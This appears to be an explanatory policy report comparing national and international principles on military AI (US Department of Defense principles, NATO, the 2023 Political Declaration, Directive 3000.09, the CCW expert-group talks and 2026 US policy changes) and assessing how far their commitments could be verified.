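# National principles on military AI: where states agree and what could be checked

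## What is a declared principle on military AI, and what would it take to check one?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of machines by armed forces for tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in an aerial image or predicting when an engine will fail. Since 2018, governments and international bodies have published principles on how armed forces should use AI. A UN expert group in Geneva affirmed ten guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in 2020, Singapore four and NATO six in 2021, and the British Ministry of Defence five in 2022. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares these lists with two later international texts and finds broadly similar headings, such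 as responsibility and reliability, but noticeably different content under some of them.

Each such official text or statement is a declaration, whatever its legal force. A commitment is a single statement within a declaration that some conduct will, should or must take place, or that a state must avoid it. The distinction matters because one declaration can mix precise commitments with empty ones. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has a preamble, ten measures and six further pledges, and an outsider could check some of these much more easily than others.

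Military AI includes more than weapons. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists actual and potential uses. Command staffs use decision-support systems, which propose targets or courses of action to people who then decide. Intelligence units use AI to pick out threats in satellite images, sensor feeds and communications traffic. In drones and other uncrewed vehicles, AI lets the machine keep operating when it loses contact with its operator. Behind the front, AI routes supply convoys, predicts which spare parts a unit will need and runs training simulators. There is also a long-running debate over AI in the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders. Most of the diplomacy has concerned a narrower category, autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated,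 can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The United States is now building a headquarters for uncrewed and autonomous forces. The Pentagon wants this command to reach initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to a weapon whether or not it contains AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians. They must refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including in their choice of weapon. States have different treaty obligations, but IHL's fundamental principles bind all of them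 as custom, as Steene and Jenks (2023) note in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both are US defence officials, and Steene helped develop the Political Declaration, so their commentary is close to the drafters' own reading of it.

A promise to obey IHL therefore adds no new duty. The more interesting commitments concern matters on which IHL has no express rule. Liivoja finds no such rule on how much a human must intervene in a weapon's operation, how reliable the weapon must be or how well its user must understand it. IHL implies some requirements on these matters, since nobody can take precautions with a system whose effects they cannot foresee, but how much it implies is open to dispute. Governments have used their declarations to set some of the missing requirements and to avoid setting others.

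Legal review is the main procedure by which a state applies this law to new weapons, and each state reviews its own. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded delegates in Geneva in March 2026 that this is a legal obligation. AI makes the review harder because an AI system's performance can change with new data, whereas an artillery shell will behave much as it did in its trials. An AI system that passes its tests in a desert may also fail in snow. Persi Paoli and colleagues conclude that such systems need repeated legal reviews throughout their service.

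Most of what states have agreed on autonomous weapons has come through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has led the work since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Consensus means that no party objects, so any one party can hold up the result. The group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), adds that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation that dislikes one paragraph can withhold its agreement from all the others.

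The likely result is a text from which delegations have cut whatever any of them could not accept. The peace organisation WILPF recorded Belgium's warning to other delegations in 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deletions. The parties agreed on a text on 4 September 2026, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), but it no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

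The UN General Assembly works differently because it can vote. In December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution passed despite votes against it from Russia and the United States, either of which could have blocked it in Geneva.

### What force a document carries

The table ranks the kinds of document from most to least binding. A text can bind a state in law, bind only the people who work for one government, or bind nobody, in which case compliance depends on the state's wish to look consistent.

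| Kind of document | Example | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Additional Protocol I; the CCW | The states that have joined it, in international law | The parties together; in the CCW, by consensus |
| Binding internal directive | US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | The staff and forces of one department | That government alone |
| Alliance strategy | NATO's AI strategy of 2021 | Nobody in law; the allies politically | The allies together |
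| Political declaration | The Political Declaration of 2023 | Nobody in law; the endorsing states politically | The endorsing states |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Resolution 80/57 of 2025 | Nobody in law; it carries the weight of its majority | The Assembly, in a later vote |
| Consensus report | The GGE's text of September 2026 | Nobody in law; no party objected to it | The CCW parties, by consensus |
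| Working paper | The draft Protocol VI of 2023 | Nobody, its sponsors included | Its sponsors |
| A leader's reported remark | An official's summary of a policy to journalists | Nobody | The speaker, at any time |

An internal directive ranks high because officers and officials have to follow it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to be rigorously tested and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed* points out that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense, which leaves out the CIA, the police and the border services. The directive also excludes mines and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and the second exclusion may cover a good deal of the software that proposes targets.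 *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

A government can also rewrite such a directive without other states' consent. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It also rescinded a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*.

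Texts lower in the table tend to have more signatories and less force. About 60 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by late 2024. It changes none of their legal obligations, but it ranks above a General Assembly resolution because each endorser promised to implement the measures itself. Resolution 80/57 mostly calls on states to continue talks and finish a text. Support for a resolution can also be brief. The United States voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one. The GGE's consensus text ranks lower still because it consists of elements for an instrument that does not yet exist. It is valuable because the states most reluctant to accept limits could have blocked it but let it pass.

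A document's form can mislead readers about its legal force. In 2023 Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other sponsors submitted a draft Protocol VI to the CCW. It is written as treaty articles, but it is a working paper and shows only what its sponsors would like the law to be. Spoken remarks mislead more often. People commonly say US policy guarantees a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves each use of force. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase never appeared in the department's policy. An official who uses it promises more than the directive does, and nobody can hold the department to that additional promise.

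### How deep an agreement goes

Two declarations can agree in wording only. The British principles and the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) both call for "human-centric" AI. To meet this principle, British Ministry of Defence staff must identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess the effect on each group. The Blueprint, as Liivoja observes, does not explain the term. A government could endorse the Blueprint's phrase without following any part of the British procedure.

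Agreement in conduct requires more than a shared commitment. The Political Declaration calls on states to have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications. Steene and Jenks cite US Directive 3000.09 as an example of what this means. The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with listed exceptions. The Declaration sets no timetable and leaves each state to decide which applications are of high consequence. Two states could therefore both claim to keep the commitment even if one reviewed every autonomous weapon twice and the other held a single meeting a year.

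The closest overlap is in both the conduct and the conditions attached to it. The US principles, the NATO principles and the Political Declaration all provide for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in a way nobody intended. This match is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks, because governments that copy from one another will also agree in detail. Steene and Jenks trace another clause of the Political Declaration, on unintended bias, directly to the Pentagon's principles and note its likeness to NATO's. The detail may still be useful even if it was copied.

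### Four questions and three grades

Verifiability is how far someone other than the state concerned could establish whether that state keeps a commitment. It depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What would count as a breach?
2. Does a breach leave a trace?
3. Who can see the trace?
4. Would showing it give away secrets?

Many commitments cannot be checked because nobody can describe a breach. This is usually because they rely on a word like "appropriate", which lets the state set its own standard and then judge whether it has met it. Liivoja suspects that no statement about human involvement could be much more precise and still hold for every AI system, because the involvement that the law requires depends on the system and on where it operates. That may well be right, but then a commitment broad enough to cover every system will usually be too vague to check.

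Useful traces are particularly hard to get from software. Suppose one officer studies a proposed target for ten minutes before approving it, and another approves in two seconds without reading. Unless the system records the time, both may leave the same log entry. Many AI models are also opaque even to their operators, and Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that this can hinder investigations into alleged IHL violations. They recommend traceable systems or, at least, thorough documentation and rules for preserving forensic evidence.

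Where a trace does exist, the state usually holds it. Under the Political Declaration, the methods, data sources and documentation behind military AI should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks note that this excludes anyone outside the state's own defence establishment. States have a real reason for the restriction, since a full test report on a weapon would show an enemy where the weapon fails.

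Three grades follow from the answers. They are an analytical device and no government has to accept them.

A commitment is **checkable from outside** if a breach is clear and leaves a trace that others can find without the state's help. For example, the states that endorsed the Political Declaration pledged to make their commitment to it public, and anyone can look for the announcement.

A principle is **checkable with cooperation** if a breach is clear and leaves a trace, but the state holds the evidence and would have to show it. The question about secrets affects how much the state would lose by cooperating, and so how likely it is to cooperate, but does not change the grade. Verification methods are largely ways to reduce that loss.

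A principle is **not checkable as worded** if nobody can say what would count as a breach, or if a breach would leave no evidence. The grade includes "as worded" because redrafting can help. For example, a duty to record who approved each strike, and when, would create evidence to check.

Under one measure in the Political Declaration, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they sufficiently understand what it can and cannot do. Letting an operator approve strikes without any training would plainly breach this measure. Armed forces keep course lists, syllabuses and test results, so a state could show an ally or an inspector that its operators had attended a course without revealing much about the weapon. With the state's cooperation, an inspector could therefore confirm that the training took place, but could not tell whether it gave operators a "sufficient"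 understanding unless states had first agreed on a standard.

The preamble of the same document says that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". This is the diplomatic form of "AI will serve peace". A state that fields a new autonomous weapon will say that the weapon deters attack and so makes everyone safer, and its rival will say the opposite. Neither claim describes conduct that the state has ruled out for itself. The preamble's statement can't be checked as worded, because even an inspector with every log and training record would not know what to look for. Putting the same words in a treaty would not make them easier to check.

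## How can the declarations be compared fairly?

Comparing declarations usually means turning each one into a row in a table. A coder chooses the documents, splits them into single commitments, matches each commitment to an item on a common list, notes its strength and any conditions, and then counts. The result depends almost entirely on the choices made before the count, and two careful coders can choose differently.

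### From documents to a count

To choose the documents, a coder has to decide what counts as military AI. *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) describes a Dutch naval weapon, Goalkeeper, that can target incoming missiles largely on its own but runs on an optimisation algorithm, not on AI. A search for AI principles could miss the rules that govern Goalkeeper, while a search for rules on autonomous weapons would find them but miss the rules for software that routes supply convoys.

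The next step is to split each principle into separate commitments, because one principle often contains several. In its 2021 reliability principle, NATO promised that AI applications would have explicit, well-defined use cases and that it would test their safety, security and robustness throughout their life cycle. These are two commitments because an ally could write down the use case and skip the tests.

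The coder then needs a common list of principles. Drawing the list from the documents keeps the coder's theories out, but its vocabulary then comes mostly from whichever governments and organisations have published most.

Each match also needs a record of how strongly the commitment is worded. Otherwise "must test", "should test" and "should test where appropriate" would all score one. A strongly worded sentence can also contain conditions. In NATO's text, clear human responsibility "shall apply", while the reference to human rights law is qualified by "as applicable".

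### The UNIDIR mapping of 2023

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) made the first systematic attempt at such a comparison for all states. *Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023) started from the AI principles of 11 intergovernmental bodies. Only two of these sets, NATO's and the guiding principles of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, concerned defence. The others included World Health Organization principles on AI for health and a Council of Europe charter on AI in the courts.

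Anand and Deng then searched 193 states, found 26 that had adopted a set of AI principles, and used these sets to refine the list. For example, they split reliability into three principles because states used it to mean testing a system for the circumstances of its use, being able to carry on if the system fails, or training it on good data. The final list also happened to have 26 principles. Each had a short definition based on the "lowest common denominator" of what its adopters meant. Anand and Deng credited a state with a principle whether its text gave the principle a heading or only mentioned it while explaining another one.

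| Principle | Meaning in the list, shortened | States (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | AI should not create or reinforce unintended bias | 25 |
| Inclusiveness | Everyone should have access to the benefits of AI | 21 |
| Human oversight, judgement or control | People should choose what to delegate to AI and be able to step in when it misbehaves | 19 |
| Compliance with law | AI should comply with national and international law | 18 |
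| Should not harm | Nobody should develop AI with the aim of harming or deceiving humans | 9 |
| International cooperation | States should cooperate to avoid a malicious arms race and promote safety rules | 5 |
| Redundancy | Users should not over-rely on AI and should be able to continue if it fails | 2 |

Only the United States and the United Kingdom had principles written for defence, so at least 23 of the 25 states counted under impartiality, and at least 17 of the 19 under human oversight, were included because of general or civilian texts. The counts therefore do not show that nearly every state with a policy opposes bias in military AI, or that almost three-quarters want human control over it.

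Some of the definitions make little sense for armed forces. Armies don't give everyone access to the benefits of their targeting software, and a state that builds an AI-guided missile intends to harm someone. Anand and Deng called their findings preliminary and warned that some of their principles might not apply in defence, or might apply differently. Quoting "25 of 26" as a measure of military agreement leaves out these warnings.

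The rule for choosing documents also had odd effects. Anand and Deng accepted a state's general AI principles as long as the text did not exclude defence, so a state could be counted even if its text never mentioned defence. They counted China on the basis of three civilian texts, one of them a draft pledge of self-discipline for the AI industry, but excluded Russia because its code of ethics explicitly rules out military application.

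Anand and Deng also left out France. It had a defence ministry report on AI and an ethics committee's opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons, but it had not adopted a set of principles that they could compare one to one. They included Singapore on the basis of a civilian governance framework rather than its 2021 principles for military AI, which Liivoja lists. They did say that their desk research might have missed some texts.

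These choices mostly overstate agreement on military AI. Counting only states with principles does too, because 25 states are 96% of the 26 that have them but 13% of those searched. None of the 26 is African. The mapping probably understates agreement in one respect, though. Anand and Deng used the eleven Geneva guiding principles to build their list but did not credit them to individual states, even though the parties to the CCW, including Russia, endorsed all eleven by consensus in 2019.

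Broad headings are also widely shared outside defence. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 general national strategies. Ethical use of AI appeared in 68 of them. The strategies differed much more over human rights goals, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin call this divergence within convergence. They define convergence as movement towards a common point over time, which a single count like UNIDIR's cannot show.

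### A worked example: the Pentagon and NATO

Two short texts are enough to show how much the coding matters. One is the list of five principles in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). The other is NATO's list of six from 2021, which NATO restated under the same headings in 2024. A simple measure of overlap divides the number of items that the texts share by the number of different items in the two together:

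overlap = shared ÷ (items in A + items in B − shared)

The Pentagon's labels are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The Pentagon explains "equitable" in terms of minimising unintended bias, so it pairs naturally with "bias mitigation". All five American labels then have a NATO counterpart, and only NATO's lawfulness is unmatched. The overlap is 5 ÷ (5 + 6 − 5), or about 0.83.

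That figure depends on a judgement. A coder who goes strictly by the words would count "equitable" and "bias mitigation" as different principles and get 4 out of 7. Another could get 6 out of 6 by crediting the Pentagon with lawfulness because, as Liivoja points out, the United States accepts the duty to obey the law without listing it as a separate principle.

Recoding by required conduct means going through the explanations under the labels. On one reasonable split, the Pentagon's text holds ten commitments and NATO's twelve. Nine of them match:

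- judgement and care in developing and using AI
- human responsibility for it
- steps against unintended bias
- methods and sources open to audit or review
- explicit, well-defined uses
- testing throughout a system's life
- building systems for their intended functions
- detecting and avoiding unintended consequences
- being able to shut down a system that misbehaves

Only the Pentagon requires its personnel to understand the technology. Only NATO requires compliance with the law, understandable applications, and appropriate interaction between people and machines. The two share the other 9 of the 13 requirements, so the overlap falls to 0.69.

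Coders could reasonably dispute several of these decisions. Training staff to understand a system and designing a system that people can understand are counted separately here because they are different activities. A lenient coder would merge them because both serve the same end, and might also credit the Pentagon with a commitment to lawfulness. A strict coder would reject two of the nine matches. The Pentagon wants the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system, whereas NATO wants the ability to take steps "such as" these, so a different step might satisfy NATO's principle. The Pentagon's commitment on intended functions covers design and engineering, while NATO's also covers use.

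| Coding | Shared | All | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, by exact wording | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Labels, with "equitable" paired with "bias mitigation" | 5 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Labels, with the Pentagon also credited with lawfulness | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Conduct, strict | 7 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Conduct, as listed above | 9 | 13 | 0.69 |
| Conduct, lenient | 11 | 12 | 0.92 |

The six scores range from 0.47 to 1.00, even though none of the coders misread the text. The score of 0.69 is probably the easiest to defend, but splitting the sentences differently would change it too. An overlap score is therefore of little use unless the coder also publishes the list of matches. The scores also don't measure conditions, so "appropriate levels of judgment and care" counts as a perfect match no matter how differently two allies interpret "appropriate".

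Labels can also hide agreement. Singapore's four principles are responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Only two of these are among the Pentagon's five, so the lists share 2 of 7 distinct labels, an overlap of 0.29. But Singapore covers bias under "reliable", and the Pentagon covers safety and security under its own "reliable". If we compare subjects instead of labels, the lists share three of five topics, an overlap of 0.60.

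### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

Even an accurate translation can make declarations hard to compare. UNIDIR's list separates responsibility (18 states) from accountability (17 states). The French word *responsabilité* can mean either, so a coder working from a French text has to guess. The distinction is unclear in English too. Liivoja finds that none of the seven texts he compares defines the two terms, and that the Geneva guiding principles seem to use them interchangeably.

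Readers can easily mistake a blank cell in a comparison table for a refusal. Eight of UNIDIR's 26 states did not score for compliance with law, but this does not mean that they claim a right to break it. The British defence principles have no heading for lawfulness, yet the policy paper they belong to commits the ministry to always complying with British and international law in its use of AI. A fair table needs separate codes for "accepts", "rejects" and "silent", and the coder should look for a second document before marking a state as silent.

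States also have different reasons for not signing, which a count of signatures does not show. UNIDIR helped run five regional consultations on military AI in 2025, and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports why some states had not endorsed the outcome documents of the REAIM summits. Some objected to the content. Several Latin American states, for instance, feared that a reference to nuclear weapons in the 2024 Blueprint could legitimise such weapons. Others had no national policy yet, needed clearance from several ministries, or first saw the text at the summit. Reliance on English was a further obstacle.

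A state can endorse a declaration without having a national policy. Some governments said in the consultations that they could endorse a REAIM text because they already had a national position, while others said the texts were helping them write one. For the second group, an endorsement shows at most an intention, which may not last after the official who arranged the endorsement leaves. States complained that the people in charge of the subject change often and leave no institutional memory.

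Alliances increase the risk of counting the same commitment more than once. NATO based its principles partly on its members' existing approaches and offered them as a baseline for allies, some of which already had national principles. A table with one row for the United States, one for NATO and one for each ally would count the Pentagon's ideas many times. Including the EU would add to the double counting, since most EU members are also in NATO. One remedy is to give each text a single row and list the states behind it in a separate column. A reader can then count the texts that contain a commitment, and count each state behind those texts only once.

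### Closer reading and direct questions

Later studies mostly examined fewer texts in more detail. Liivoja compares only seven but sets their wording side by side under each principle. He also looks at what international law already requires on the same point, which UNIDIR's count did not include. This shows where a principle adds to existing law. The principle of harm mitigation, for example, covers many more kinds of harm than the rules on attacks do.

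His method can also show what every text omits. None of the seven treats predictability as a principle in its own right, although delegates in Geneva have often discussed it. Liivoja concludes that negotiators should not list "-ilities" in a new instrument without defining each one. However, the only national texts in his sample are American, British and Singaporean, so it does not directly cover national policy in China or Russia.

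UNIDIR moved from coding documents to asking officials. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) draws on an earlier round of five regional consultations and identifies six points of "nuanced" convergence and five of divergence. One point of convergence is compliance with international law, but officials meant different things by it. Latin American states gave more weight to human rights law and interpreted humanitarian law according to its purpose of limiting the effects of war. In most other regions, officials were more concerned with what the law permits and how to comply with it. Asian states stressed realistic monitoring and enforcement. UNIDIR's earlier table would have recorded all these positions in the same way, as a tick under "compliance with law".

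The 2025 round revealed a sharper disagreement, about what "responsible" means. Some states think responsible AI means keeping the technology from making weapons more lethal. Others think a responsible government has to pursue military AI, within the law, because of how wars are now fought. Both groups could sign the same declaration on responsible military AI and expect opposite things from it.

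Consultations have their own weaknesses as evidence. The hosts decide whom to invite, and Afina mostly reports views by region or as those of "a number of states", so readers often cannot tell which government holds a view. Nobody can hold an unnamed government to what its official said in a meeting. For the largest military powers, published texts are still the better source.

Afina and Mannsperger take a third approach, describing four countries (the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China) one at a time, based on what their officials said at a UNIDIR conference in March 2025. This lets each government use its own categories, some of which would fit badly into a common list. The Emirati official, for instance, emphasized long partnerships with foreign suppliers, with shared intellectual property and built-in transparency, more than safeguards added after a purchase. UNIDIR's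 26 principles have no obvious place for that. The Singaporean official named inconsistent terminology across delegations as an obstacle to agreeing on norms. A coder who standardizes the terms to compare the declarations may therefore report an agreement that the delegations have not yet reached.

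## What have the United States and NATO declared?

The American texts begin with the Pentagon's five principles of February 2020, which cover human responsibility, unintended bias, auditable methods, testing and the ability to switch off a misbehaving system. The Pentagon calls these principles ethical, though any buyer would want software that works and can be switched off. Liivoja finds no coherent ethical theory behind the word "ethical" in such lists and thinks some of the principles are merely prudent.

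One way to judge how much a declaration commits anyone to is to check whether each commitment specifies who must act, what they must do and when. With those details, an auditor knows whom to question, which record to request and when it should exist. The 2020 principles provide few of them. They mention "DoD personnel" and "relevant personnel" but no office or post, and they set no deadlines. The testing commitment comes closest, because testing must continue across a system's life cycle, but no principle requires a project to stop if the tests are missing.

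The Pentagon later supplied some of this detail, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sent to Congress in October 2026. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed the principles and set six priority areas. A 2022 plan, known as the Pathway, divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to specific organisations and offices. One line of effort required the military services and defence agencies to designate or hire leads for responsible AI, which an auditor can check by asking for the leads' names.

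GAO still treats the principles as current policy. They now carry more weight for weapons than they did in 2020, because the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 reproduces all five and requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with them.

### Directive 3000.09

The American rules for autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the original in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March 2026 that the latest update was in January 2023.

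The directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is part of a design rule and does not require anyone to approve each strike. The directive permits autonomous weapons and sets out how the department may build them. According to Breaking Defense, a Pentagon official said when the revision came out that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

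Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither the 2012 version nor the 2023 version explains what an "appropriate" level is or who decides. It also notes that "will" replaced "shall" throughout the 2023 version, which makes obligations look like predictions. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change only followed the department's style guide. That explanation is plausible, and the objection to "appropriate" is more serious.

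Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show what the system is doing and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A test team could check the area limit by setting a boundary on a range and seeing whether the weapon crosses it, but no such test exists for "appropriate".

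The strongest commitment in the directive is the senior review, which takes three approvals at each of its two stages.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
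| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | The system, its controls, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |
| Later changes | A substantially altered version needs a new review | The same, and a monitoring scheme is in place |

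This commitment specifies who must do what, and when. The directive's glossary defines the two stages that require approval. For a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", a fixed decision point in American procurement. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, so the Pentagon can't avoid the second approval by calling the weapon a prototype.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

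- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against sudden or mass attack, and fire only at objects
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects
- systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects

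The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is the widest. Software in such a weapon may find targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The operator may choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" does not count as one. The definition also depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. A homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify if the crew's tactics make it likely that its seeker will detect only the targets they chose. The same missile could be exempt under one plan of use and need six signatures under another, and a foreign engineer who took it apart could not tell which applied. Procurement guidance must require officials to document each claim to an exemption, so there should be a record, but the Pentagon holds it.

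The directive does not cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms. Its terms are also less settled than its glossary suggests. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons, and urges the department to tighten its definitions.

Any of the reviewing officials can also ask the deputy secretary to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. The review is weakest in wartime, when it would matter most, because that is when commanders are most likely to want an untried weapon quickly.

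Outsiders can't see whether the reviews happen. A Pentagon spokesperson told a reporter in 2023 that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress can see more, because the defence authorization act for 2025 requires yearly reports to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The senior review can therefore be checked with the Pentagon's cooperation, but the Pentagon currently owes that cooperation only to other parts of the US government.

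### The Political Declaration, measure by measure

The Political Declaration of 2023 contains much of the same material but leaves out the named officials. Each of its ten measures describes what states "should" do.

| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Military organisations | Adopt and implement principles for responsible AI | Not stated |
| Law | The state | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, and consider how AI could help protect civilians | Not stated |
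| Oversight | Senior officials | Oversee AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons | During development and deployment |
| Bias | The state | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | Not stated |
| Care | Relevant personnel | Exercise appropriate care | During development, deployment and use |
| Auditability | The state | Use methods, data and documentation that its own defence staff can audit | During development |
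| Training | The state | Train those who use AI, or approve its use, to know its limits and not to over-rely on it | Not stated |
| Defined uses | The state | Give AI explicit uses and design it for them | Not stated |
| Testing | The state | Test safety, security and effectiveness, and check that systems that keep learning remain safe | Throughout the life cycle |
| Safeguards | The state | Build in ways to detect failures and respond, for example by switching a system off | When a system misbehaves |

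None of the measures sets a date. The stages in the last column cover most of a system's life. Where the actor is "the state", no particular person is responsible for a failure.

The six pledges that follow the measures use the firmer word "will". Endorsing states pledge to implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate" information about implementation. They also pledge to support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to one another, refine the measures and promote them to everyone else. The pledge to release information could have made the other pledges easier to check, but each state decides what is appropriate to release, and a single page on a ministry's website might be enough.

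Liivoja notes that the State Department, which keeps the list of some 60 endorsers, describes the Declaration as a "normative framework". That suggests Washington meant it to be more than technical advice. The Declaration has no expiry date, secretariat or procedure for leaving, and it remains "in force" only in the sense that its endorsers have not disowned it. The United States did not endorse the REAIM summit's text in 2026, but that decision did not cancel the Declaration, which is a separate document.

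### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy memorandum. Its stated aim is to accelerate American dominance in military AI (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. GAO reports that the strategy sets new timelines, puts the department on a wartime footing and measures new AI by its effect on missions.

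The strategy left the five principles in place but changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's name for putting them into practice. According to GAO, Responsible AI now involves using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Defense One (2026) quotes the relevant heading, which replaces "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", and a passage that rejects models with ideological "tuning". The 2026 definition is largely about restrictions that suppliers may not impose, whereas the 2020 principle of responsibility was about how personnel should behave.

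The same strategy requires the under secretary for research and engineering to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Companies that sell AI models usually attach a policy listing forbidden uses, but under the new language they cannot forbid the Pentagon any use that the law allows. This demand led to the dispute with the AI company Anthropic described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

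The "any lawful use" contract language removes a restriction that the Pentagon could not lift by itself. Officers must still follow the law, including the law of war, and department policies such as Directive 3000.09, but the department can change its policies. There is a reasonable argument for removing the supplier's restriction, since elected governments, rather than software suppliers, arguably should decide how their forces fight. But outsiders could at least read a supplier's published policy.

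The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive it. That would give the Pentagon another way to bypass the senior review, besides the deputy secretary's waiver. However, the board's declared targets are obstacles to data sharing and software certification, and it may never waive a weapons review.

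The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required a revision of the directive by about 3 September. It also required yearly reviews, which CSIS points out are the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published its proposals for the definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 wording on human judgement, exemptions and waivers may have changed.

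The order to revise the directive specifies an official, an act and a deadline, so it is more precise than almost anything in the 2020 principles. But it gives little detail on what the new version must contain. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that operates in line with applicable law. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. The memorandum's accountability section holds commanders responsible for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. These limits are real, but they do little to protect civilians in another country's war.

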